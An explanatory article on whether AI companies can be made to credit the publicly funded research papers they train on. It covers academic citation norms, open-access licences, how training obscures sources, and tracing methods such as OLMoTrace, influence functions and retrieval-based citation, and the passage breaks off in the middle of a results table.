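# Can AI companies be made to credit the publicly funded research they train on?

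## What academic citation assumes and where public funding comes in

AI companies build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by training them on enormous collections of text, including research papers. Taxpayers paid for many of those papers, and many of their authors published them under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work if they credit its creator. Universities and journals also expect scholars to cite the work they build on, whatever its licence. But a model that answers from its training cannot reliably name the papers behind the answer, so their authors usually get no credit.

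Whether anyone can make AI companies credit the publicly funded research they train on is partly a technical and partly a legal question. It also depends on what citation is and on the conditions it assumes, which scholars rarely state because those conditions mostly hold among them.

### What a citation is for

Attribution means connecting a text or a result to the people and works it came from. Citation is the academic form of attribution, a reference precise enough for a reader to find the work. Creative Commons' *Attribution & AI Outputs* (2026), a brief from the organisation behind the best-known open licences, describes how attribution credits earlier creators, supplies evidence for claims, as when a student's essay points to a source, and lets sceptical readers examine the underlying sources and researchers try to reproduce the result.

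According to *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), researchers cannot secure appointments, promotions or funding without credit, which they have claimed chiefly by publishing in journals since the mid-nineteenth century. Bachman gives the example of mathematics in *The Leiden Declaration*, a commentary on a statement that mathematicians issued about AI. A mathematician can spend years proving one theorem and get a single line on a CV for it. Invitations, grants and tenure come later and depend on other people crediting the work, often by citing it.

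The law professor Brian Frye objects in *Aspirational Attribution* (2026) that nobody has shown that compulsory citation makes scholars produce more. Most scholarship is never cited, and Frye thinks legal scholars have stronger reasons to write, such as tenure, promotion and research funding. His objection about the missing evidence is fair, but his point about other reasons is less convincing, because these are largely the rewards that Bachman thinks come from credit.

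Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, observes that research on whether AI models cite properly deals almost entirely with verification, meaning whether the linked document supports the claim. Credit and provenance, the record of where information originated, get little attention. A chatbot can therefore do well on a citation test while the person who had the idea gets no credit. Even a correct link may not help that person's career. Ai2's *Making AI citations count with Asta* points out that databases such as Google Scholar count citations in papers, but nobody has been counting those in chatbot answers.

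### What citation takes for granted

Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Provenance Problem* that citation norms rely on a scholar being able to identify the relevant source and having consciously engaged with it. Human memory already makes this difficult. In cryptomnesia, a person reproduces an idea they have met before while believing it to be their own. In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász describes how this happens when someone hears an idea in conversation, forgets the conversation, and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He likens this to a language model that has the conversation in its training data.

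The list of sources also has to be short enough to write down. Custom keeps it short because citations are, in Bachman's phrase, "only first-order". A proof cites the proofs it relies on directly, but not normally everything those proofs relied on. Results further back in the chain of dependencies therefore get less credit, even when everyone follows the custom. Bachman expects AI-generated proofs to multiply faster than human ones. If they do, human results will move further back in the chain and drop out of the reference lists.

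Citation also assumes that readers can check references. A news feature in Nature reports an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer-science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one reference that an AI system may have invented, up from about 0.3% in 2024. The analysts could find these suspect references because anyone can look up a published reference, but when a paper leaves out a real source, readers have nothing to look up. Problems with citation also predate AI. eve.gd's *on citations ai and not reading* (2025) argues that the core problem is whether scholars read the works they cite, and objects to the use of references as signals.

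Finally, peers have to be able to punish an omission. A scholar who fails to cite the paper that came first will get emails asking for the citation, and reviewers may ask for revisions, according to 4gravitons' *Academia Tracks Priority, Not Provenance* (2025). Plagiarism is treated more severely. Frye calls it "the only capital scholarly offense" and says that even an unsubstantiated accusation leaves a stain. These penalties don't require a court. Creative Commons describes academic citing as a social norm that rests on professional courtesy, reputation and institutional guidelines. Such a norm works on people who need their colleagues' good opinion.

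### The provenance problem

Earp and colleagues describe a thought experiment in which these conditions fail. A researcher types fragments of a half-formed argument into ChatGPT and gets back a coherent paragraph. It seems to say just what the researcher was trying to say, so the researcher edits it lightly and adds it to the essay. But its sequence of ideas closely follows an obscure paper, Smith (1975), which was in the model's training data. The researcher has never heard of Smith and the model does not mention her, so the essay is published without a citation and Smith gets no credit for ideas she worked out half a century earlier. Earp and colleagues call this the provenance problem, in which the chain of credit breaks although nobody has lied or been careless.

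How the idea got into the paragraph matters. If the researcher had pasted Smith's paper into the chatbot and then forgotten to cite it, that would be ordinary negligence. If the model had found the paper by searching the web, the researcher could in principle trace the idea back to Smith. The hard case is when the idea comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, because they have no labels showing which document shaped them.

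Even if the researcher disclosed every prompt and draft, so that readers knew the paragraph was not all the researcher's own work, Smith would still go without credit. The missing citation also harms the debate. Suppose that García (1978) found an error in Smith's argument and Müller (1981) repaired it. Readers who never learn Smith's name cannot use it to find either paper, and may have to rediscover the error.

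Earp and colleagues concede that the model might have produced the same paragraph if Smith had never written a word. One obscure article among millions has only a tenuous link to any particular output. A well-known paper in a small field probably did make a difference, and a text as widespread as the Bible almost certainly did. So the obscure scholar, who could most use the credit, has the weakest claim to have caused the output. Stunlaw's *Provenance Anxiety* (2025) criticises the scenario for a different reason, that it does not separate automating a writer's work from augmenting it. Stunlaw also points out that Earp and colleagues acknowledge using language models to write their own article.

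### Prior, supporting and contributing sources

Distinguishing three relations between a source and a text clears up much of the confusion about what the researcher or the company owes Smith.

A *prior source* is the work that first published an idea. Smith (1975) is the prior source of the argument in the essay, whether or not her paper influenced the model's output. 4gravitons argues that academic citations track this relation. Physicists speak of Yang–Mills theory because Yang and Mills published it and Wolfgang Pauli did not, though Pauli seems to have had the idea earlier and to have done most of the key calculations. There is also evidence that Yang had read a letter from Pauli on the subject.

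A *supporting source* is a document that a reader can open to check a claim. Müller (1981) would be a supporting source for the essay, and so would a later textbook, even if the model was trained on neither.

A *contributing source* is a training document whose presence changed what the model produced. It may have been Smith's paper, Müller's, or a set of lecture notes that retold the argument without naming anyone. *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression* (2024) offers a counterfactual test for whether a source contributed, under which an author who does not acknowledge a work should have been able to produce the same result without knowing of it.

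The distinction between supporting and contributing sources comes from computer science, where Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, gave both a common form. Take a statement z from the model's output and a document s. A scoring function v(z, s) measures how well the document qualifies as a source for the statement, and the attributions are all the pairs that reach some threshold α:

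A = {(z, s) : v(z, s) ≥ α}

For a supporting source, which can come from anywhere, v measures whether the document backs up the statement. For a contributing source, which has to come from the training data, v measures how far the document influenced the model to produce the statement. A document can score high on one measure and low on the other. If a model gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres, any decent astronomy page supports the figure, but that page may not have contributed to the model's answer. Conversely, Worledge and colleagues report that methods for finding influential training documents sometimes pick out ones unrelated to the content of the answer.

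If academic custom is to cite the prior source, then the researcher should cite Smith even if the model arrived at her idea by chance. A thorough literature search would be enough to show that the citation is due, without looking inside the model. But that duty falls on the person who publishes the essay. If the company had a duty because it trained a model on Smith's paper, that would be a duty to credit contributing sources, which academia has hardly tried to enforce even among its own members. Scholars do thank people for "helpful discussions" in their acknowledgements, but, as 4gravitons remarks, no one considers these thanks for hiring or promotion.

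### Nobody cites everything they have read

Even if Smith's paper did change the output, the company could answer that learning from a paper has never obliged anyone to cite it. A physicist's reference list leaves out the school textbooks, the lectures and most of the articles that the physicist learned from.

Judge William Alsup used similar reasoning in June 2025, in a suit that book authors had brought against Anthropic, the maker of Claude. "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts," he wrote in the order, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025). He considered it unthinkable to make people pay each time they recall a book or draw on it in their own writing. Meta likewise told the US Copyright Office that generative AI works in a way "similar to human learning". Even some critics of the companies accept the comparison.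 Downes, who defends open access because nobody gets ideas from nothing, sees no real difference between what an AI system does with texts and what people do over a lifetime of education.

The usual reply is that the companies copy at a scale no reader could match, and then sell the result. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3* (2025) rejects the comparison with human learning because people keep imperfect impressions of what they read, whereas training involves perfect copies and yields a model that can create "at superhuman speed and scale". It adds that a student may not copy every book in the library just because the purpose is to learn. As for selling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* recorded over one billion dollars in annual revenue from Claude's paying users. For Downes, the conflict begins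 when companies want to commercialise the result.

Both sides have borrowed these arguments from a dispute about copying and payment, and they do not transfer neatly to credit. Adding a name to a reference list is a far smaller burden than paying a royalty, so Alsup's point is much weaker when credit is all that anyone asks for. But the duty to cite has never depended on scale or profit either. A best-selling monograph needs the same references as a free preprint. The reply based on scale and profit is at most a reason to create a new duty for AI companies, and it does not show that the existing duty to cite already covers training.

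Nobody cites everything they have read, but a scholar who publishes Smith's distinctive argument as new is expected to credit Smith, even if they have forgotten the source. Earp and colleagues treat this unintentional copying, called cryptomnesia, as a wrong to the original author. Frye, a critic of the rule, reports that academic norms purport to require attribution even of work the author did not know. The comparison with human scholars therefore counts against a duty to cite the whole training corpus, but it supports crediting a distinctive idea that appears in a published result.

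Someone would still have to separate distinctive ideas from common knowledge. Frye proposes assuming that whatever a model produces is conventional wisdom, which nobody owns. That may have been reasonable for chatbot prose a few years ago, but it is hard to maintain now that, as Juhász says, AI has surpassed human problem-solving in some areas of mathematics.

### How publicly funded papers become open

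Open access means making research free for anyone to read. Decker, a professor of strategy at Birmingham Business School, summarizes its history in *The Open Access – AI Conundrum* (2025). The movement grew in the early 2000s, and by the 2010s more and more countries were requiring open publication, arguing that the public should be able to read the research it funds. The advocates had human readers in mind and could not foresee language models. Open literature is especially attractive for training these models because it lacks the legal and technical barriers around other publications.

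Most open access papers carry a Creative Commons licence. The most common is CC BY, which permits any reuse, including commercial reuse, as long as the user credits the creator. But some papers that anyone can read for free still can't be reused without permission. One reader of Decker's essay pointed out that many articles in repositories, the online archives where researchers deposit copies of their papers, remain under "all rights reserved". US copyright law does not protect papers that federal employees write as part of their official duties, so these are in the public domain in the United States. Papers by university researchers who only hold federal grants are still copyrighted.

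Public funding does not by itself create a duty to credit. A funder's mandate requires the researcher who took the grant to release the paper, but it doesn't bind anyone who later reads the paper or trains a model on it. If the funder also insists on CC BY, those later users may have a duty to credit the author, but that duty comes from the licence. Papers by US federal scientists have the weakest legal claim to credit, even though the public pays the scientists' whole salary, because no one holds US copyright in the papers and so no one can use it to require credit.

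The argument that taxpayers fund research can also work against authors. Another reader of the essay argued that the public has already paid the researcher's salary, so the output should be free, and that AI companies that pay their taxes have contributed their share. Decker answered that the public largely does not pay salaries in UK business schools, because foreign students' fees subsidise the whole university sector. If Decker is right, both sides should rely less on the claim that research is "publicly funded".

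### Four kinds of duty and five questions

If funding does not create the duty to credit research, that duty would have to come from custom, a licence, a contract or a statute. Custom is what a profession expects of its members. A licence is permission to use a work, and it can require credit as a condition. A contract is an agreement between particular parties, such as a publisher and an AI company. A statute is a law that applies to everyone it describes, whether or not they agreed to it.

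Copyright and academic custom protect different things. Copyright covers how an author expresses an idea but leaves the idea itself free for anyone to use, a rule that Talisman's *How to Plagiarize* traces to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) and to the international TRIPS agreement. A copyright licence can therefore require credit from someone who copies a researcher's paragraphs, but not from someone who restates her argument in new words. Only custom requires credit for the argument, which is what she would most want credit for. In *Plagiarism, Copyright, and AI*, the law professors Lemley and Ouellette argue that this should not change. They accept that generative AI gets its ideas from somewhere and is bad at identifying the source, but they hold that plagiarism "is not—and should not be—a legal problem" and want universities to deal with it through their own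 norms and sanctions.

Whichever kind a duty belongs to, enforcing it requires an answer to five questions. Academic custom, applied to an ordinary scholar, has one for each:

1. What is the duty? To cite the work that came first, and the work on which the paper directly relies.
2. Whom does it bind? Whoever publishes the paper. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Attributing and situating knowledge cannot be left to language models* holds researchers responsible for every claim they publish, including those that a language model drafted.
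3. How would anyone notice a breach? Reviewers read the paper, and so, sooner or later, do the authors it should have cited.
4. Who may act on it? The neglected author, the journal's editors, or the university.
5. What is the sanction? A correction, a retraction, or the loss of a reputation.

The answers that work for a scholar start to fail at the second question when applied to an AI company. A company that releases a model without submitting anything to a journal has not published a paper, and it has no tenure case for a committee to turn down. The answer to the third question also fails because, as *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* puts it, "credit cannot be claimed for a use that cannot be observed". The reader who had invoked the taxpayer against Decker faced this problem as an author of CC BY papers. That reader could not tell when a model had used enough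 of a paper to warrant attribution, and had neither the money nor the institutional backing to take on an American AI company over it.

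## Tracing an AI answer back to the papers behind it

Whether an author can show that a model used a paper depends on what happens to the paper during training, which most AI companies don't disclose. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, is an exception. Its technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how it built the training corpus for a model of the same name.

### One paper's way through training

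Suppose Smith's university has put a scan of her 1975 article online. Ai2's crawler, a program that downloads files from the web, started from academic sites and paper repositories. It followed the instructions that websites give to crawlers and did not bypass paywalls. About a third of the 238 million PDFs it downloaded were included in the final corpus.

| Step | What Ai2 did | Documents left |
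|---|---|---|
| Crawling | Downloaded PDFs | 238 million |
| Text extraction | Turned pages into plain text, dropped spam and text not in English | 160 million |
| Duplicates | Dropped near-copies | 156 million |
| Personal data | Dropped private documents that identify people | 148 million |
| Quality filters | Dropped documents made up largely of tables or numbers | 108 million |
| Mixing | Set the share of each subject in the final corpus | 83.8 million |

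Smith's name survives all this because Ai2 deliberately kept authors' names on research papers, since authors publish under their names. But the quality filters removed URL references, so links in a bibliography presumably disappeared. For ordinary web pages, unlike PDFs, Ai2 kept the most recently crawled of several near-identical copies, which may not be the original author's.

Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fifty tokens make about 37 English words. The academic PDFs in the final corpus contain 805 billion tokens, so the average document has about 9,600 tokens, or 7,100 words. The whole corpus, which is mostly web pages, has 5.93 trillion tokens. One average paper's share is

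9,600 / 5,930,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000016

or about one part in 620 million. If it took a year to read the corpus, the paper would take up a twentieth of a second. Ai2 repeated the best web pages up to seven times, but even a paper repeated seven times would be only one part in 88 million.

In training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a stretch of text. An algorithm then works out, for each weight, which small change would have made the actual next token more probable. It averages these changes over a batch of text from many documents and shifts all the weights slightly:

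new weights = old weights − η × average gradient

The gradient gives, for each weight, the change that would make the model's predictions worse, so the algorithm subtracts it. The learning rate η is a small number that keeps each step short. The words "Smith (1975)" go through the same arithmetic as all the other words. The algorithm does not record which document caused which part of the shift, and the next batch moves the same weights again.

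### Three separate obstacles

People who say nobody can tell where a chatbot's answer came from may mean that the model's weights hold no record of sources, that outsiders cannot see the training data, or that each answer draws on too many documents to name. These claims are often treated as one, but they call for different remedies.

A model's weights can contain training texts even though they hold no labelled record of sources. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces the text. Cooper and colleagues extracted an entire Harry Potter book of more than 300 pages, nearly word for word, from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting long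 passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. The passages come out without a label, so someone has to compare them with the book to identify them.

The company, on the other hand, may well have kept the corpus. According to Judge Alsup's order in the Anthropic case, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a central library, even after deciding not to train on them. In the suit that The New York Times and other newspapers brought against OpenAI, the newspapers' lawyers had spent more than 150 hours by November 2024 searching the company's training data on machines that OpenAI had set up for them. Litigation can therefore give access to a corpus, at least to the plaintiffs in that case. They can see which texts the company collected, but not which of those texts shaped a given answer.

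That last difficulty remains even for someone who has both the corpus and the weights. A long memorised passage is easy to trace, because so many words in the same order almost certainly came from that text or a copy of it. Most answers use new wording, which makes their sources much harder to separate.

### Memorisation as evidence of use

An author who cannot see the training data can still try to get the model to reproduce their paper. According to Cooper, researchers in this field want a match of at least 50 tokens before they treat it as proof. Shorter matches may be coincidence, or the prompt may have supplied the words.

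Cooper wrote the note because people planning copyright suits had asked about a paper called *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models with some extra training could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper split each book into excerpts of a few hundred words, had GPT-4o summarise each one, and then asked the model under test 100 times to write the excerpt from its summary. For a book of 300 excerpts, that meant 30,000 attempts, or about 100 times as much text as the book itself. Any run of five words that matched any part of the book counted towards the total.

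Cooper accepts that paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine but rejects its headline figure. This seems right, and the problem would be worse for research papers, where a five-word match such as "the results of this study" doesn't prove whose study the model was trained on.

A proper match of 50 tokens would be strong evidence that the company trained on the text, though its consequences under copyright law are a separate question. Failing to find a match proves very little, because models memorise only some of what they train on and reproduce only some of what they memorise. A model is also far more likely to memorise a famous novel that recurs throughout its training data than an article that appears once. If the model paraphrases Smith's argument, there is no match to find.

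### Matching the words: OLMoTrace

With an open corpus nobody has to coax the text out of the model. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system at Ai2 that compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. For the largest model it covers, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the model's corpus includes 38.8 million academic papers. The system works in five steps:

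1. It finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that appear word for word in the corpus. A run may not continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. It keeps the unusual ones. For each run, it multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in the corpus, so that long runs of rare words get the lowest scores. It keeps the lowest-scoring runs, one for every twenty tokens of the answer. An average answer of 458 tokens keeps 23.
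3. It fetches up to ten documents for each run. If more than ten contain the run, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping runs, and merges snippets that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones, and colours them by relevance.

Reading trillions of tokens for each answer would take far too long, so Ai2 built an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are therefore next to each other, and the system finds them in about 40 steps, each of which rules out half of the remaining list. The search takes an average of 4.46 seconds on a server with 40 terabytes of disk and no graphics chips.

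Liu and colleagues give the example of an answer that says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The system highlights the phrase and shows pages that contain it, usually with a link to the original website. They used GPT-4o to grade the results, and it rated 63% of the top-ranked documents relevant to the answer.

They also warn against treating the matches as causes of the answer, or as evidence or citations for it. A matching page may not have contributed to the answer, and it may quote a claim only to reject it. The ten documents are chosen at random, so they may not include the earliest one.

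Rewording also makes a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on computer code with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share, and for longer snippets the tracing tool OLMoTrace no longer ranked the true source first. A researcher's argument paraphrased by a chatbot would be no easier to trace.

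Still, Liu and colleagues point out that the method works for any model if the provider has the full training data. Any company that trains a frontier model can afford 40 terabytes of disk. If commercial chatbots do not show word-for-word matches with their training data, the companies have chosen not to provide them.

### Estimating influence

To find contributing sources, including those the model has reworded, one would ideally train the model again without Smith's paper and see whether the answer changes. Doing this for every document would mean billions of training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. For a training document d and a question with its answer q, the score is

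I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

- L(q) is the loss on the answer, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. L(d) is the same measure for the training document.
- ∇L(q) and ∇L(d) are gradients. Each has one number per weight, which tells how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly.
- H, the Hessian, is a table of how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives less importance to changes that the rest of the training data would resist.
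- The sign ᵀ means that one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products.

A toy model has two weights. The gradient for the answer is (2, 1), the gradient for Smith's paper is (3, 0), and the Hessian correction halves the first number and leaves the second unchanged. Smith's paper scores 2 × 3 ÷ 2 + 1 × 0 = 3. Another document, with the gradient (−1, 2), scores 2 × (−1) ÷ 2 + 1 × 2 = 1. Smith's paper gets the higher score because training on it pushed the weights more strongly towards the answer.

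Real models have billions of weights. With eight billion, the Hessian would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it and compress the gradients. The formula also assumes that training has brought the loss to a true minimum, which rarely happens in large neural networks.

Researchers have nevertheless applied the method to large models. *TiKMiX* (2025) reports that Anthropic used it on a model of 50 billion weights in 2023, but that it takes too much computation to score every document in large-scale training. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored all 365 million passages in the training data of an eight-billion-weight model at Google DeepMind. The stored gradients filled 87 terabytes. At the same rate per passage, gradients for the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's training data would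 fill over 900 terabytes, and more if long documents had to be split.

Tracing is becoming less demanding of storage and computation. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) cut storage by up to twenty times and applied its method to a model with 70 billion weights. The most accurate version answered 1,000 queries in 14 minutes, using 1.3 terabytes of stored gradients. Those gradients covered only 3.8 million examples from the last stage of training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Covering a full corpus would first require computing gradients for all of it, which takes a substantial fraction of the computation used in training.

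### Documents that state a fact and documents that move the answer

If a company paid for all this, would it get a list of papers to cite? Chang and colleagues tested their method, TrackStar, on 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in. They compared it with BM25, which only matches shared words and uses no information about the model. For each method, they checked whether the top ten passages included one that states the fact. They also trained the model for one more step on each of those passages and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

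| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar (influence) | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Simple word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact. The passages TrackStar found influenced the model's answer more, but many of them are passages no scholar would cite. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, TrackStar's top passage was a note on a recording by an orchestra in Amsterdam. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was a biography of a Californian professor whose first name is Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name.

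An extra training step on a document shows how it would change the finished model, which may differ from its effect during the original training. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) therefore tested influence more directly by retraining, using much smaller models. For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that named both the city and the country, as well as sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was too common. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

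Accuracy on these facts barely fell, going from 20.5% to 17.3% for the model trained on Wikipedia. The removed sentences had evidently mattered for the 261 facts that model lost, so a good tracing method should have ranked those sentences at the top for the original model. But on average they made up at most 26% of the top ten. In a second corpus, of public domain and openly licensed texts, the figure was 35%. With one method, two thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia named only one half of the fact, for instance Paris without France.

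One explanation is that the methods are still poor. When Li and colleagues removed single examples from a small training set and retrained, their scores correlated with the real effects of removal at only about 0.40. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies that found a similarly weak match in language models, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes that no method is best on every task.

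But the small fall in accuracy suggests another explanation, that models learn facts from scattered mentions that never state them. If so, better mathematics will make the list of contributing sources more accurate, but the list will still look nothing like a bibliography. The difference may be smaller in the largest models, since Chang and colleagues found that influential passages were more likely to state the fact as models grew. Even in their largest model, however, the influential passages were very different from the passages that stated the fact.

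### Five hundred papers with the same result

A result that many papers repeat raises a different problem. Suppose 500 papers in a corpus state the same result, Smith's was the earliest, and a model learns the result after training on any 20 of them. Removing any one paper, including Smith's, leaves 499, so the model's answer does not change. A test that removes one paper at a time therefore gives all 500 a score of zero, although the model could not have learned the result without them.

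Economists divide credit in such cases with the Shapley value. To calculate it, they would add the 500 papers to the corpus one by one in random order and give the credit to the paper that enables the model to learn the result, which is always the twentieth. Smith's paper has a 1 in 500 chance of being twentieth, so its share is 1/500, and the shares of all the papers add up to one. Calculating the shares for a real model would take a great many training runs.

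It would also give Smith no more than each of the 499 authors who repeated her. Someone who posted 500 copies of a restatement would collect half the credit if the copies got past the duplicate filter. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) want to remove the incentive to post such copies by crediting the oldest of several similar sources. This follows the academic rule of citing the prior source, and it requires publication dates rather than influence scores.

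Experiments show that repetition makes the existing methods less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. When each fact appeared in one document, a method called TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Repetition can also make the scores too high. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), two near-identical documents may each look highly influential, though adding both has about the same effect as adding one.

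Some of this can be fixed. Yu and colleagues note that the usual gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives to the right word. At p = 0.99 only a hundredth of the signal is left, so the words a model has learned best are the hardest to trace. When they removed the factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, the share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. That large improvement is a serious reason to doubt that tracing is hopeless. However, the method has not yet been shown to work on a full training corpus, and even a complete list of the 50 documents would not settle which of them deserves the credit.

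### When the training text comes from another model

Tracing becomes harder still when a model trains on text that another model wrote. After the main stage of training, Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens of selected material. According to the breakdown in *Olmo 3*, more than half of this material was synthetic, meaning that models had written or rewritten it. The synthetic text includes mathematical web pages that Ai2 had the Chinese model Qwen3 rewrite, and step-by-step reasoning from Google's Gemini.

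Suppose that Qwen3 trained on Smith's paper and used her argument in one of these texts. Even a perfect tracing tool for Olmo 3 would lead only to the synthetic text. Ai2's own corpus is open, but tracing the argument back to Smith's paper would require Qwen3's training corpus, which its developer has not published.

Rewriting can also change which licence applies. An existing collection of rewritten mathematics pages came with restrictions because its makers had used Meta's Llama models. Ai2 wanted to release its data freely, so it made its own version with Qwen3 to avoid those restrictions. But a company could use the same method to avoid a duty to credit authors. Wührl and colleagues call this laundering data through intermediate models, and argue that the original authors should still get credit.

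### Is attribution impossible?

In August 2024, the journal Nature published an editorial about academic data in AI training. Price (2024), in *AI Firms Must Play Fair When They Use Academic Data in Training*, quotes its call for firms and regulators to "agree the rules of engagement". The passage reprinted in The Living Library's *AI firms must play fair when they use academic data in training* states that "attribution is impossible when a large commercial LLM uses millions of sources" to produce an answer. The editorial recommends that tools for scientists look up relevant papers and cite those, but concedes that this gives no credit to the work used to train the model.

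Whether attribution is possible depends on what counts as attribution, so "impossible" is too strong. Wührl and colleagues separate three grounds for crediting a source: the output resembles it, it influenced the model, or the company used it at all. Resemblance works for exact wording, as OLMoTrace showed eight months after the editorial, but much less well for ideas. The editorial is still right in practice about influence. Researchers can now rank sources by influence at a scale that seemed impossible a few years ago, but nobody has shown that the rankings are accurate enough for a company to use in deciding whom to cite.

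If a company cooperates, the easiest option is to credit every source it used, regardless of the source's effect. This requires a list of the corpus but no analysis of the model's weights. Being listed among 83.8 million documents would do little for a researcher whose career depends on citations, but the list would let authors check whether a company had used their work.

A court or auditor with access to the corpus could get some of this information now by searching for a few distinctive sentences from Smith's paper, which would show whether the paper was there and how many copies there were. An index like Ai2's would return the results in seconds. Public training-data summaries usually list only datasets or websites, so authors usually can't learn this from them. Someone without access to the corpus would have good evidence that the company had trained on the text if the model reproduced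 a passage of 50 tokens or more that was not in the prompt.

In a dispute over one answer, influence scores could give an expert a list of documents to read. They should not be used to decide who gets paid or blamed. Sindlinger and colleagues themselves warn that errors in the scores could lead to unfair compensation and unwarranted blame.

Retraining is more promising for large groups of papers, such as everything from one publisher or funder. An expert could train two small models, one with the papers and one without, and compare them. Repeating all the experiments that Sindlinger and colleagues report would take about 730 hours on a single graphics processor, which is within the means of a court-appointed expert. The company would surely object that results from small models are a poor guide to its own models, and the expert could not rule that out on present evidence.

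## Chatbots that search the web and cite what they find

Crediting sources is much easier when a chatbot looks them up after a user asks a question. In this process, called retrieval, software fetches documents and the model writes its answer from them, so the company can record which pages the model read for each answer. All the major AI companies now offer web search, and their chatbots usually link to some of the pages they found.

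### From question to link

Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool* and Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* (2026) describe how Claude searches the web and cites what it finds. In Anthropic's example, the question is when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born.

1. The model chooses whether to search.
2. It writes a query, "claude shannon birth date", and a search engine returns web pages.
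3. Software divides the pages into chunks, gives each chunk an identifier, and adds them to the text that the model reads before answering.
4. The model writes the answer and marks claims with the identifiers of chunks that support them.
5. Software turns the identifiers into links. The link in the example leads to Shannon's Wikipedia article and comes with up to 150 characters from it.

Whether a chatbot searches at all matters a great deal to researchers. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a question depends on recent or changing information, and answers directly when it concerns established facts, mathematics or the fundamentals of science. Once a finding is common knowledge in its field, Claude will therefore tend to answer from what it learned in training, without a link. Developers can instruct it to search more often.

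Companies also differ in when they attach the links. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that Perplexity and ChatGPT choose citations while writing, whereas Claude selects passages first and then writes from them. Other systems write the answer first, then look for sources that support it. The reader sees the same kind of link, even though a source found this way may have contributed nothing to the answer.

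### Two ways to quote a source

A link to a forty-page paper is of limited use without the relevant passage. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that quotes relevant passages from documents the user provides. Software splits each document into sentences, Claude outputs the positions of the sentences it is citing, and the software copies those sentences from the document. The quotation therefore matches the document's text, but it may not support the claim, and Claude may leave a claim uncited.

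The French company Pleias, which trains small models only on public domain and openly licensed text, chose another method. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes its Pleias-RAG models, which generate quotations as part of the answer and can shorten them to the relevant words. Langlais and colleagues found that Anthropic's chunks were sometimes as long as a paragraph, which made checking cumbersome.

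But a model that generates a quotation can get it wrong, so Pleias cannot guarantee that the words match the source. Langlais and colleagues report benchmarks that measured whether the final answers were right, not how often the quotations were exact. Still, an application could catch most misquotations by searching the source for the quoted words and rejecting any quotation it cannot find.

### The Attribution Crisis study

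In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many of the pages read by chatbots are cited in their answers. They did the study for the AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at the Social Science Research Council in the United States. They used records from LMArena, a website where people put a question to two AI systems and compare the answers. The sample contains 13,929 answers to about 7,000 queries from March and April 2025. The answers came from eleven models with search switched on, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar.

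For each answer, they calculated

attribution gap = relevant pages visited − pages cited

Strauss and colleagues identified the visited pages from the search logs that the companies returned with the answers. They treated every page in a log as relevant and counted a link as a citation only if its page was in the log.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
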